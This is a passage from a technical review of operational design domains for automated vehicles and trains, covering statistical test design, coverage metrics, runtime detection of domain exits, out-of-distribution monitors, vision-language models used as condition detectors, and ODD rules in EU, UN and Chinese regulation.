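2. **Dependencies.** The modeller draws an arrow between two attributes and describes the relation, either as a rule (no snow in warm weather) or as a function (temperature rises towards midday).
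3. **Joint distribution.** An algorithm keeps the marginal distributions exactly as entered and otherwise follows the described relation as closely as possible.
4. **Noise.** A setting loosens the relation, so that fog can occasionally occur at midday.
5. **Bayesian network.** The program sorts the attributes so that each comes after those it depends on, then calculates its probabilities for each of their values. Testers can draw random cases from the resulting network.

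For example, suppose the weather is cold 30% of the time, it snows 5% of the time, and snow occurs only in the cold. These three facts determine the whole table:

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No snow | 25% | 70% | 95% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Without the rule, a program that treated the two attributes as independent would put snow in warm weather in 3.5% of the test cases.

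For noise between ordered classes, Wiesbrock gives each pair of classes *i* and *j* a weight of exp(−β(*i* − *j*)²), then rescales the table of weights until it matches the original marginal distributions. Suppose railway lines are split evenly between urban and high-speed, and curves evenly between tight and gentle. With β = 1, the expected pairings (urban with tight, high-speed with gentle) each have a probability of 36.6%, and the other two have 13.4% each. As β approaches 0, all four probabilities approach 25% and the dependency disappears.

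### When to stop testing

Wiesbrock gives two rules for the number of tests. One sets a margin *d* around the measured failure rate *p̂*:

```
n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂
```

Here *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and the system passes if *p̂* is more than *d* below the limit. The other rule assumes that the true failure rate is about half the limit, and caps both the chance of rejecting such a system and the chance of accepting one whose true rate is at the limit. The table compares both rules with the failure-free rule for a limit of 1 in 10,000, with *d* and the expected failure rate each set to half the limit.

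| Rule | Tests | Failures allowed | Chance that a system with half the permitted failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 29,956 | 0 | 22% |
| Margin around the measured rate | 76,832 | 3 | 47% |
| Restriction on both errors, 5% each | about 315,000 | about 22 | 95% |

Under each rule, a system that fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 cases has about a 5% chance of passing. The additional tests benefit the developer by making a good system less likely to be rejected by chance.

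A system can meet an overall limit and still do badly on one group of cases. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a rail system is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, so the system meets its requirement. Wiesbrock therefore applies the limit to each group separately and draws the test cases from the PEON with skin colour fixed. Each group would then need about 300 million failure-free tests.

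### The train example and the source of the probabilities

Wiesbrock's main example is obstacle detection for automatic trains. The PEON describes a track as three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. High-speed lines tend to have longer, gentler sections than urban ones. Other branches add weather, signals, roads that cross the track, stations, woods and cars. A program samples an abstract case, such as a "fast" vehicle, then picks a value from the range that word covers, such as 87 km/h from a range of 50 to 150 km/h. It can then render the scene as a simple diagram, which customers can check before anyone pays for realistic images.

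The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary PEON of this kind to create prototype tests for a railway object detector. This shows that people can build and maintain such a model, but not yet that the resulting failure rates are correct. Wiesbrock leaves a comparison with conventional methods on a concrete system to future work. The model is also greatly simplified; for instance, cars don't slow down as they approach a crossing.

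Wiesbrock takes the frequencies from weather services, railway institutes, official statistics and internet searches. Where data are lacking, the modeller can use statistical theory, and some distributions in the example are uniform. Weather statistics describe a place over a year, but tests have to reflect the conditions that vehicles meet. If people stay at home in blizzards, heavy snow will make up a larger share of a weather station's records than of the kilometres a fleet drives.

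Errors in the frequencies matter most when failure rates differ widely between conditions. In the animal example, a dog share of 50% instead of 43% lowers the accuracy only from 90.7% to 90%. Suppose instead that a network fails in 1 in 100 cases in heavy snow and 1 in 100,000 otherwise. If heavy snow makes up 0.1% of driving, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 50,000. If it makes up 1%, the rate is about 1 in 9,100, which exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. Estimates of how often rare conditions occur can easily be wrong by this factor of ten.

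Even if the frequency of each condition is right, a wrong assumption about how conditions depend on each other can distort the estimated failure rate just as much. Suppose low sun and wet roads each occur 10% of the time, and the network fails only when they coincide, in 1 in 500 of those cases. The overall failure rate is 0.2 in 10,000 if the two conditions are independent, 2 in 10,000 if they always coincide, and zero if they never do. Wiesbrock recommends checking the frequencies and correlations against recorded data. This check works best for common conditions.

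### Measuring the coverage of recorded driving

Developers often take test scenarios from recorded traffic, so they need to know whether the recordings cover the ODD. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, sort scenarios into categories, such as a car cutting in, and attach tags for relevant aspects of the ODD. They count the number of scenarios, *N*, for each pair of tag and category. A pair scores 1 if it has at least *n* scenarios and *N*/*n* if it has fewer. The coverage is the average score. If there are only two pairs, one with 12 scenarios and the other with 500, the coverage for *n* = 100 is 56%.

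They tested the measure on HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways that covers more than 40,000 km of driving. With ten categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. For *n* = 100, their counts give 96.6%, because nine of the 180 pairs have fewer than 100 scenarios. The rarest pair, with 12 scenarios, combines a lane change ahead of a following vehicle with another vehicle moving to the right. A developer can use such gaps to decide what to record next.

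The 18 tags describe vehicle types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres. None describes weather, light or the road, so a dataset with no rainy drives could also score 100%. The authors suggest taking the tags from the ODD, which would correct this for every attribute the ODD lists.

On a second measure, about 75% of the moments in the recordings belonged to at least one of the ten scenario categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100% without any new data, so the score depends strongly on how the categories are defined. De Gelder and colleagues warn that very general categories can produce full coverage while missing important details, and they leave the choice of a sufficient score to future work.

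### Splitting an ODD into micro-ODDs

Testers can also divide the ODD into smaller domains and handle each separately. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposes such "micro-ODDs" for calculating safe following distances. If a large ODD includes icy roads, a single distance that is safe throughout it will be much longer than necessary on a dry road.

One way to cover the ODD is to divide it by how hard each vehicle can brake and calculate the worst-case following distance for each cell. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car on ice must stay 727 m behind a vehicle with excellent grip. If the following car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the one ahead at no more than 1 g, 40.5 m is enough. A split is worthwhile only if it allows a much shorter distance in a common situation and the vehicle can tell which cell it is in. Choosing the right cell remains uncertain,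 but the calculation within each cell is exact, and engineers can stage its worst case as a physical test.

A test at the lowest grip in a cell covers the rest of the cell, because less grip always means a longer stopping distance. But nobody knows which image in a cell is the most difficult for a neural network.

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) show that the worst case can be surprising even without a neural network. They tested software for a shunting locomotive in a simulation of a Munich rail yard, limited to one short route under a clear sky between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divided the task into four micro-ODDs. They used cubes with edges of up to 3 m rather than a list of possible obstacles, because the locomotive has to stop for any object in its path. They ran eight variations with seven cube sizes each, counting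 no cube as one size, for a total of 56 test runs.

The software grouped laser measurements into objects and detected small cubes reliably, but detection became intermittent as the edges approached 2 m, and it missed larger cubes. Testing only the 0.5 m cube, on the assumption that the smallest obstacle is the hardest to detect, would have missed this problem. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track, because its map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points and misplaced the curves. With no obstacle present, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

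These are good results for 56 runs, but the faults were in ordinary software and easy to reproduce. Tests with plain cubes also reveal little about how a camera network would respond to different colours and textures.

### Inside, across and outside the boundary

ISO 34503 recommends testing correct operation inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. For a Level 3 motorway feature limited to rain below 2.5 mm/h, the tests could look like this:

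| Position | Rain during the test | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Steady at 1 mm/h | Engage and drive |
| Across, going out | Rises from 1 to 4 mm/h | Ask the driver to take over in good time |
| Across, coming in | Falls from 4 to 1 mm/h | Stay off at first, then allow the driver to engage |
| Outside | Steady at 4 mm/h | Refuse to engage |

Tests outside the ODD matter because drivers may try to use the feature there, and ISO gives refusal to engage as an example of the correct response. Tests that cross the ODD boundary also check timing. ISO says the system should predict an exit early enough to hand over control, stop or continue in a more limited mode, so a feature that reacts correctly but too late fails.

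Testers should violate one ODD condition at a time. If they test only in heavy rain at night, a feature with a broken rain check will still not engage because it is dark, and the test will miss the fault. Aviation's modified condition/decision coverage criterion requires tests to show that each condition independently affects the decision. NIST considers the criterion unsuitable for neural networks, but it can be applied to the rule that compares conditions with the ODD, because that rule is ordinary code. If the ODD requires a motorway, daylight, light rain at most and visible lane markings, five tests are enough: one that meets all four conditions and four that each violate a different one.

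Those five tests check the rule but not the measurements it uses. With the imprecise rain gauge and cautious cut-off described earlier, either response is acceptable between 1.9 and 2.5 mm/h, so a test in that range can't fail.

If a neural network judges whether lane markings are visible, the feature must detect all of 29,956 independent exits from the ODD caused by worn markings for testers to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 such exits. A team that staged 20 a day on a test track would need about four years.

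## Detecting an ODD exit while the system runs

In a staged test, the tester knows when the conditions changed and can measure whether the feature detected the change. On the road, the vehicle has to estimate its current operational domain (COD) from its own sensors and any outside information it receives, and keep comparing that estimate with the ODD as it drives.

### From a sensor reading to a stop

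ISO 34503 describes the process in one clause. For the Level 3 motorway feature that needs daylight, visible lane markings and rain below 2.5 mm/h, the steps are:

1. Sense each attribute. A rain sensor, a camera, a satellite receiver and a digital map each supply readings.
2. Estimate the COD. Software turns the readings into attribute values, such as "rain at 2.1 mm/h" and "markings visible".
3. Compare the COD with the ODD. A program evaluates the rule for these values.
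4. Forecast the boundary. Software estimates when the conditions will stop satisfying the rule, "with sufficient time buffer".
5. Respond. The feature asks the driver to take over, continues in a degraded mode (at a lower speed, for example) or performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Formal notation makes only the third step exact. ISO requires that the ADS or a dispatcher "shall be able to compare the defined ODD with the COD", and allows a safety operator or dispatcher to do the monitoring during trials. But the standard's scope excludes monitoring requirements, so a manufacturer can follow it without stating how many exits the vehicle misses, how long it takes to detect one or how often it raises a false alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a survey from the University of York, recommends setting such figures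 early in development. For example, a developer could require a detector to find a set percentage of problem cases and raise false alarms in no more than a set percentage of normal ones.

The time needed depends on the speed and the response. At 108 km/h, a vehicle travels 30 m every second, so it covers 300 m if the driver has ten seconds to take over. If the driver doesn't react and the vehicle then brakes gently at 2 m/s², it needs another 15 seconds and 225 m to stop. The feature would have to forecast the ODD exit at least 525 m ahead. It can do this with a map if the exit is the end of the motorway, but a windscreen sensor can't measure rain half a kilometre ahead, and a bend may hide a bank of fog.

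A sharp limit can also make a feature switch on and off repeatedly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of an ODD that excludes network delays above 250 ms, in a place where the delay stays close to that value. One remedy is to use separate limits for leaving and re-entering, as a thermostat does. The motorway feature could hand over when rain reaches 2.5 mm/h and stay off until it has remained below 2 mm/h for five minutes. It would switch less often but also stay off in some conditions that its ODD allows.

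An undetected exit may have no visible effect at first. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes an ADS that has left its ODD without detecting it and can still drive, but can no longer perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. For example, a feature designed to stop on the hard shoulder could drive normally along a stretch of motorway that has none. If a fault then occurred, the vehicle would stop safely only by luck.

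### How many alarms are false

An ODD with many attributes needs many checks, and each one can raise a false alarm. Suppose a feature makes 20 checks, and each wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time when the vehicle is inside its ODD. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

```
1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%
```

If the feature ran all 20 checks once a minute, and each independently gave a false alarm 1% of the time, it would raise a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. To reduce the combined false-alarm rate to 1%, each check could be wrong only 0.05% of the time. False alarms are less of a problem when the errors occur together. If all 20 checks were each wrong 1% of the time, but always at the same moments, the combined rate would also be 1%.

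A developer could require a check to fail three times in a row before it raises an alarm. If errors are independent, this would cut the total false-alarm rate from 18.2% to about 0.002%. But a dirty lens can produce the same wrong reading every time. The requirement would also delay the feature's response to a real exit by two readings.

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose 1% of driving is outside the ODD, and a monitor detects 95% of those moments but also raises an alarm in 2% of the moments inside. In 10,000 moments, the results would be:

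| | Outside the ODD | Inside the ODD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, about 32%, are correct. If half the runs on a test track are outside the ODD, 98% of the same monitor's alarms there will be correct, so a test report can overstate how reliable the alarms are on the road. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise the share of correct alarms on the road to 83%, while the 18.2% false-alarm rate of the 20 checks would lower it to 5%.

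False alarms can be dangerous because, as Ünal and colleagues point out, an unnecessary fallback or disengagement in dense traffic is a safety hazard. Hodge and colleagues consider avoiding missed detections more important than a good overall score in safety-critical uses, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. A driver who has repeatedly taken over for no reason may respond slowly when an alarm is real.

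### When the monitor fails with the system

The calculation assumes that the monitor detects 95% of exits whatever their cause. In practice, it may detect the smallest share of exits in the most dangerous conditions. Vehicles often estimate the COD with cameras and neural networks, which often work badly in the conditions that an ODD excludes.

For example, the motorway feature needs visible lane markings because it steers by them. A second network might check this requirement by classifying the markings in the same camera images. On a wet road at dusk, a seam of tar can shine like a white line. The first network might then steer along the seam while the second classifies the markings as clearly visible.

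Suppose that on worn stretches of road the steering network is wrong in 5% of images, and the monitoring network misses the problem in 5%. Both fail in only 0.25% of images if their errors are independent, but in 5% if both fail on the same images, in which case the monitor provides no protection. Training another network to check the monitor doesn't solve this, because that network would need an ODD too, as Christensen and colleagues point out.

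The circularity is more serious for some attributes than for others, because a condition may be much easier to recognise than the objects it hides. Dense fog turns a camera image almost uniformly grey, and a simple program can measure the loss of contrast even though no network could find a pedestrian in that image. Darkness is easy to detect for the same reason. The circularity is most serious for attributes such as worn markings, where the monitor has to solve nearly the same task as the network it protects.

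Developers can also measure some attributes directly with rain sensors, thermometers and light meters, without relying on the same cameras. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, note that cameras, radar and lidar provide overlapping information but have different weaknesses in bad weather and poor light. They also warn that engineers have to model shared causes of failure separately. Wet snow, for instance, can cover both a camera and a lidar. A radar that works well in fog can't detect whether the paint on the road is visible.

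A map can supply the road type, the tunnels and the limits of a geo-fence without a network having to recognize them while the vehicle drives. But it won't include roadworks that began this morning, and a small positioning error can make a vehicle on the motorway appear to be on the service road beside it. Weather services can warn of rain far beyond the range of the vehicle's sensors, but their figures describe an area rather than the vehicle's exact location.

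Remote staff can recognise a strange situation that no list of attributes includes, but they usually see it through the vehicle's own cameras, so a dirty lens affects them too. The video also arrives late. With a delay of 250 ms, a vehicle at 108 km/h moves 7.5 m before its image reaches the operator. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) points out that remote driving depends on a stable network connection, and that gaps in coverage can split its ODD into separate "ODD-Islands". It proposes combining remote driving with an ADS so that each compensates for some of the other's limits. The vehicle still has to detect when it needs help, unless each vehicle has its own operator watching it all the time.

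### Recognising attributes with vision-language models

An ODD can contain hundreds of conditions, and training a separate detector for each would take a lot of resources. Ünal and colleagues therefore tested vision-language models on ten photographs for each of their 232 concepts. They measured recall, the share of the 2,320 photographs for which a model named the labelled concept.

GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on how the request was worded. With all the concepts in one list, recall was 0.40. Five separate requests, each about one group of concepts, raised it to 0.59, and detailed instructions for reasoning step by step raised it to 0.73. Recall fell to 0.22 when the model first had to identify the type of road and then choose only from concepts that suited it. A mistake about the road could rule out the right answer in the second step, and the same can happen in any monitoring chain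 where one estimate depends on another.

Ünal and colleagues then gave four models the best set of instructions:

| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The weather column covers 12 concepts with only 120 photographs, so small differences in it mean little. The gap between Gemini and GPT-4o is about four photographs. The photographs were also easier than ordinary driving scenes, because the team chose clear examples, mostly in daylight.

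Each photograph had only one label, so this test could not measure false alarms. A second test measured them using Mapillary Vistas, a set of street photographs with more complete labels but broader categories. Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled elements, but only 71% of the elements it reported were correct. GPT-4o found 92.2% of the labelled elements, and 82% of those it reported were correct.

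Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a vehicle to rely solely on such a model. They recommend using it to check routes in advance, when a person can correct its mistakes. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Speed may remain a problem, since the best instructions used more than 24,000 tokens (word fragments) and five requests for each image.

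### Unfamiliar inputs and excluded conditions

A vehicle could meet an overturned lorry on a dry motorway at noon and still be within its ODD, so even perfect measurement of every ODD attribute would not flag the hazard. Out-of-distribution detection addresses this problem by comparing inputs with the training data instead of conditions with a specification.

A typical detector gives each new input a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. One kind of score is the distance to the nearest training examples. Another comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary road scenes will often reconstruct an unfamiliar scene badly, so a large error suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. Some detectors use the driving network's confidence, but networks are often highly confident about inputs unlike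 anything in their training data.

Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution detection" broadly enough to include detecting an ODD exit. Their example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe nevertheless separates three problems:

- A Chinese sign is outside the ODD.
- A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images include too few examples of it.
- The training images include another European sign, but the network failed to learn it because of how the developers set up the training.

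An ODD monitor could detect the Chinese sign by checking which country the car is in. It would miss both European signs, because neither violates an ODD limit. A detector that compares images with the training data might flag the rare sign, but it would probably accept the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training images. It would also miss an ODD exit into familiar conditions, such as the rain at 4 mm/h.

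Hodge and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily unsafe. They cite a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes its camera images unfamiliar but doesn't affect whether a chair is in the way. An ideal detector would ignore the ceiling, but it would have to distinguish the parts of an image that matter for the task from the rest.

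Familiar-looking inputs can also be dangerous, because a new object may have the same texture or shape as a known one. The survey lists this as an open problem. It also cites a comparison in which 20 detectors performed clearly worse when their training data contained wrong labels. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, even though a vehicle needs the result in time to respond.

### Three monitors for a landing camera

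Dario and colleagues compared an ODD monitor with two other kinds on the runway-detection task. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the landing cone. An out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these values was at the extremes of the training data. The third monitor compared values from one of the runway network's last layers with those produced during correct detections.

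They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network counted as wrong if it missed the runway, reported a false one or drew its outline too inaccurately. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column of the table follows from the published figures:

| Monitor | All images rejected | Rejected although the network was right | Accepted although the network was wrong | Error rate among accepted images |
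|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reduced the errors that got through from 20.2% of all images to 10.5%, but mostly because they rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the errors to 12.0%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted.

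This comparison is somewhat unfair because the ODD monitor is designed to enforce the landing cone, not to predict errors. Every image it rejected was outside the cone, so each rejection was correct by that standard, even when the network had found the runway. The monitor also had the advantage of exact positions, which came with the synthetic images. In flight, it would have to get positions from satellite and inertial sensors, which have errors.

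In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the images with fog, blur, noise and different brightness levels, changes that the ODD monitor could not detect from the aircraft's position. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 40% of the images with light fog, 79% with medium fog and 95% with thick fog. The ODD requires clear weather, so these rejections were correct responses to an ODD exit. They still counted against the monitor whenever the network was right, which it was in 71% of the images with thick fog.

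That monitor did much worse with frosted blur. At medium strength, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, yet the monitor rejected only 19.4%, almost the same share as for unaltered images. The blur evidently had little effect on the four properties the monitor measured. The monitor of internal values was the most selective on unaltered images, but in the strongest noise it caught fewer than 6% of the network's errors.

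Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement one another but reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems. An engineer who wanted only to enforce the ODD could accept the rejections outside the cone and add a sensor for fog. Handling the remaining errors inside the ODD would still require a better network or a better way to predict its mistakes.

### Estimating confidence from the conditions

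A monitor can also report how much to trust the neural network in the current conditions instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do this by turning their fault tree for an automated parking system into a Bayesian network that combines operating conditions with estimates of how complete the training data are and how uncertain the object detector is. To estimate the detector's uncertainty, they run it several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its outputs vary.

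While the vehicle drives, software enters the current weather, road type and speed into the Bayesian network, which calculates a confidence score. If the vehicle detects rain, for example, the software sets the weather to "rainy" and the score changes. The two researchers demonstrated this in the driving simulator CARLA, where a script changed the weather during the run. They did not report how often a low score preceded a missed pedestrian, so the demonstration shows that the calculation can run during driving but not that its warnings are reliable.

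The score also depends on whether the vehicle has identified the weather correctly. A safer design would treat a sensor reading as uncertain evidence about whether it is raining. Suppose a sensor detects rain 90% of the time when it is raining and never reports rain on a dry day. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain and the sensor reports "dry", the chance that it is raining is about 1%. If the forecast gives an 80% chance, the same reading leaves a chance of about 29%. In the second case, the monitor could lower its confidence even though the sensor reported no rain.

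Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use recorded simulations to refine the ODD's limits automatically, but two rules in their published example contradict each other. One places speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. The other, under the same light, fog and sun conditions, places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rainfall value is at most 1.84. A monitor that applied both rules would classify 60 km/h with a rainfall value of 1 as both inside and outside the ODD. Someone should check the refined rules before they are used in a vehicle, and a solver could find contradictions like this one.

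### A safety argument for automated trucks

Developers also have to justify the claim that the whole chain works. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, by Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, gives an example of such an argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. Their ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The argument's main claim is that a truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves this ODD.

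The argument has three supporting claims: the system has the correct attribute values, it recognises an exit, and it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The first divides into separate claims about road type and snowfall. This structure helps investigators locate a fault. If a truck keeps driving in a blizzard, they can find out whether it failed to detect the snow, applied the wrong rule, or detected the exit but didn't stop.

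The general template had no claim about the manoeuvre, so the developers in the example had to add one for the trucks. Loba and colleagues treat such an omission as a sign that the template needs improvement. The example also has no claim about forecasting, although ISO calls for the system to anticipate an exit. A truck could satisfy all three claims and still begin to stop only after it was in heavy snow.

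The paper proposes checking the snowfall claim after deployment by measuring the false negative rate, the share of heavy snowfalls that the truck fails to detect. If the rate exceeds its limit, the developer first looks for the cause and, depending on the result, might revise the limit, change the sensors or narrow the ODD. A second measure is how often a minimal risk manoeuvre brings the truck to a safe stop. The example is illustrative and includes no measured values for either measure.

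The false negative rate is difficult to measure because a truck that misses heavy snow doesn't record it as heavy snow. The developer needs another record of the snow, such as data from roadside weather stations or notes from people who review the camera recordings. To show with 95% confidence that the trucks miss fewer than 1 in 100 heavy snowfalls, the developer would also need them to detect 299 independent snowfalls without missing any. If 50 trucks each met heavy snow twice a winter, this would take three winters. It would take longer if several trucks were caught in the same storm, because those cases would not be independent.

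## Declared limits in regulation and in road incidents

A manufacturer that wants to sell driverless vehicles in Europe must declare the vehicles' ODD to an approval authority. The UN's vehicle forum and the Chinese government have written similar requirements. The rules differ on which conditions the manufacturer must declare and what the vehicle must do when it reaches a limit.

### What the EU requires

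*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that, without supervision, drive in a predefined area, drive between fixed points, or park themselves. Its definition of an operational design domain repeats the core of the J3016 definition, including the phrase "specifically designed to function".

The manufacturer sets the ODD and enters it in the information document that accompanies the application. The vehicle must check the conditions before activation, detect when one of them no longer holds, and anticipate exits. The conditions it must recognise include:

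- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category, such as the number of lanes
- geographical area, if applicable.

The Commission sets no thresholds for the items on the list, such as a rainfall rate or light level, and doesn't state how accurately the vehicle must sense either. The word "include" also leaves the list open, so a manufacturer could add an unlisted condition such as standing water.

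ISO lets a vehicle continue in a degraded mode when it approaches the edge of its ODD. The Commission also allows temporary restrictions, such as a lower speed, as part of a control strategy. But a vehicle that reaches the boundary must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Within that limit, stopping from 50 km/h takes at least 24 m, and a safe place to stop may be much farther away.

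The Commission also defines unreasonable risk by reference to the ODD, as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations "within the operational design domain". If a manufacturer excludes snow, the comparison no longer covers driving in snow, but the vehicle must then recognise snow and stop.

The manufacturer must also describe the limits, such as "no snow", in an operating manual and give the manual to the owner, the transport operator and the relevant authorities. The Commission does not require the manufacturer to publish the manual, so other road users may never see the limits.

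### An apparent exit from a car park

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for automated valet parking. The rules are a step towards approving vehicles with this function in unlimited numbers, whereas the small-series scheme allows up to 1,500 registrations per type a year.

One new rule lets a vehicle that "only appears to leave the ODD", perhaps because of a brief positioning error, continue at once after confirming that it is still inside. This is reasonable in a car park, where the speed limit for the feature is 30 km/h and satellite signals are often poor. But the Commission doesn't state how long the vehicle may take to confirm its position or what it should do in the meantime, so a tester who simulates a five-second positioning error has no expected output for that period.

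Another rule depends on the "smallest relevant object", which the Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, and testers place it in the vehicle's path, on ramps and behind curves. Taken alone, the definition has the same weakness as an ODD defined by where a system performs safely, because a feature that can't detect a crawling child could pass with a larger object. The rules prevent this by separately requiring the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, and by letting the approval authority set the pass criteria and demand additional scenarios.

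The amendment also includes whether people are in the vehicle as an ODD condition, which goes slightly beyond J3016 towards the wider Chinese concept.

### The UN rules

The UN forum prepared two versions of its rules. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and the other is a global technical regulation that countries write into their own law. According to a Federal Register notice from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each country is expected to begin this process but may decide that it can't adopt the text.

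The forum adopted the rules in June 2026, and UN News (2026) expected them to enter into force in roughly one month. But the type-approval version, draft Regulation No. 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, manufacturers must describe in the ODD geographic limits; the type, condition and speed limits of roads; weather and lighting; and other road users. These categories closely match the branches of the ISO taxonomy.

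According to a Japanese delegate who co-chaired the drafting group, the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). An authority will therefore judge the ODD mainly as part of the manufacturer's safety argument. This approach suits a system whose inputs nobody can list in full, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same boundary.

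The drafting group also discussed companies expanding to new cities. Under wording recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a company might not have to change its ODD if the new city falls within the existing limits and the company has considered the conditions there. It would have to amend its safety case if the city has different traffic laws or its road users behave differently. Local driving customs, which Koopman and Fratrik count among the ODD factors, could therefore change what the company must prove without changing the declared ODD.

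GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a shorter definition of the ODD: the conditions under which a feature "is designed to operate". The ODD therefore remains a statement of intention. The same proposal replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which is more accurate when the weather has changed and nobody has broken a rule.

### Operational design conditions in China

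Chinese manufacturers declare operational design conditions (ODC), which include the ODD. A Chinese draft guide to market access, *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）*, lists the other parts as the state of the vehicle, the state of the driver and passengers, and any other necessary conditions. *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* justifies the wider term by noting that the vehicle's internal state also determines whether an ADS can operate safely.

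The Chinese car blog 车圈寻访社 (2026), in *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？*, gives examples of the added conditions. They include the driver's attention, posture and seat belt, and the health of the sensors and the digital map. For a hypothetical Level 3 motorway feature, the ODD and the ODC could give different results:

| Situation on the motorway | Inside the ODD | Inside the ODC |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight, driver awake, all sensors working | yes | yes |
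| The same, but the driver has fallen asleep | yes | no |
| The same, but the front camera has failed | yes | no |
| Rain at 4 mm/h, driver awake, all sensors working | no | no |

Under J3016, the failed camera would count as a system failure rather than an ODD exit, while one rule in an ODC can cover both kinds of event. The conditions are still no easier to detect. The vehicle may have to use another camera, and perhaps another network, to judge whether the driver is paying attention.

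The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45312-2025 Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025) sets out how to write an ODC. OpenODC, an independent project that converted the standard to machine-readable form, counts 144 elements in seven categories. Five describe the ODD, one covers the vehicle and one covers the people in it.

The standard requires a clear "allowed" or "not allowed" for each element in the declaration, and defines what both answers mean:

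- **Allowed.** The element does not affect activation. The ADS must be able to identify it and continue to perform the whole driving task.
- **Not allowed.** The element prevents activation or causes the ADS to exit. The ADS must be able to identify it and respond with a reasonable control strategy.

A tester therefore has an expected output for every declared element. If a manufacturer marks 40 elements as not allowed, for example, introducing them one at a time takes at least 41 tests, including one that satisfies every condition. The ADS also has to identify the allowed elements continuously, so if a manufacturer allows potholes, the car must detect them as well as cope with them.

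A declaration under the standard need not cover all 144 basic elements, because a note in the standard describes an ODC as a selection of them at different levels of detail. The blog, however, reports that manufacturers must mark every item.

For many elements, the manufacturer must give more than a yes or no, such as a range of lane widths, the severity of potholes, or the degree to which it allows a covering such as ice, oil or stagnant water. It can also state the maximum length of road without markings, which would settle the earlier problem of lane lines that fade for an intermediate distance. However, the suggested terms for the quality of the markings are "clarity" and "blur", which are as vague as ISO's, even though the State Administration requires an ODC to be objective and unambiguous.

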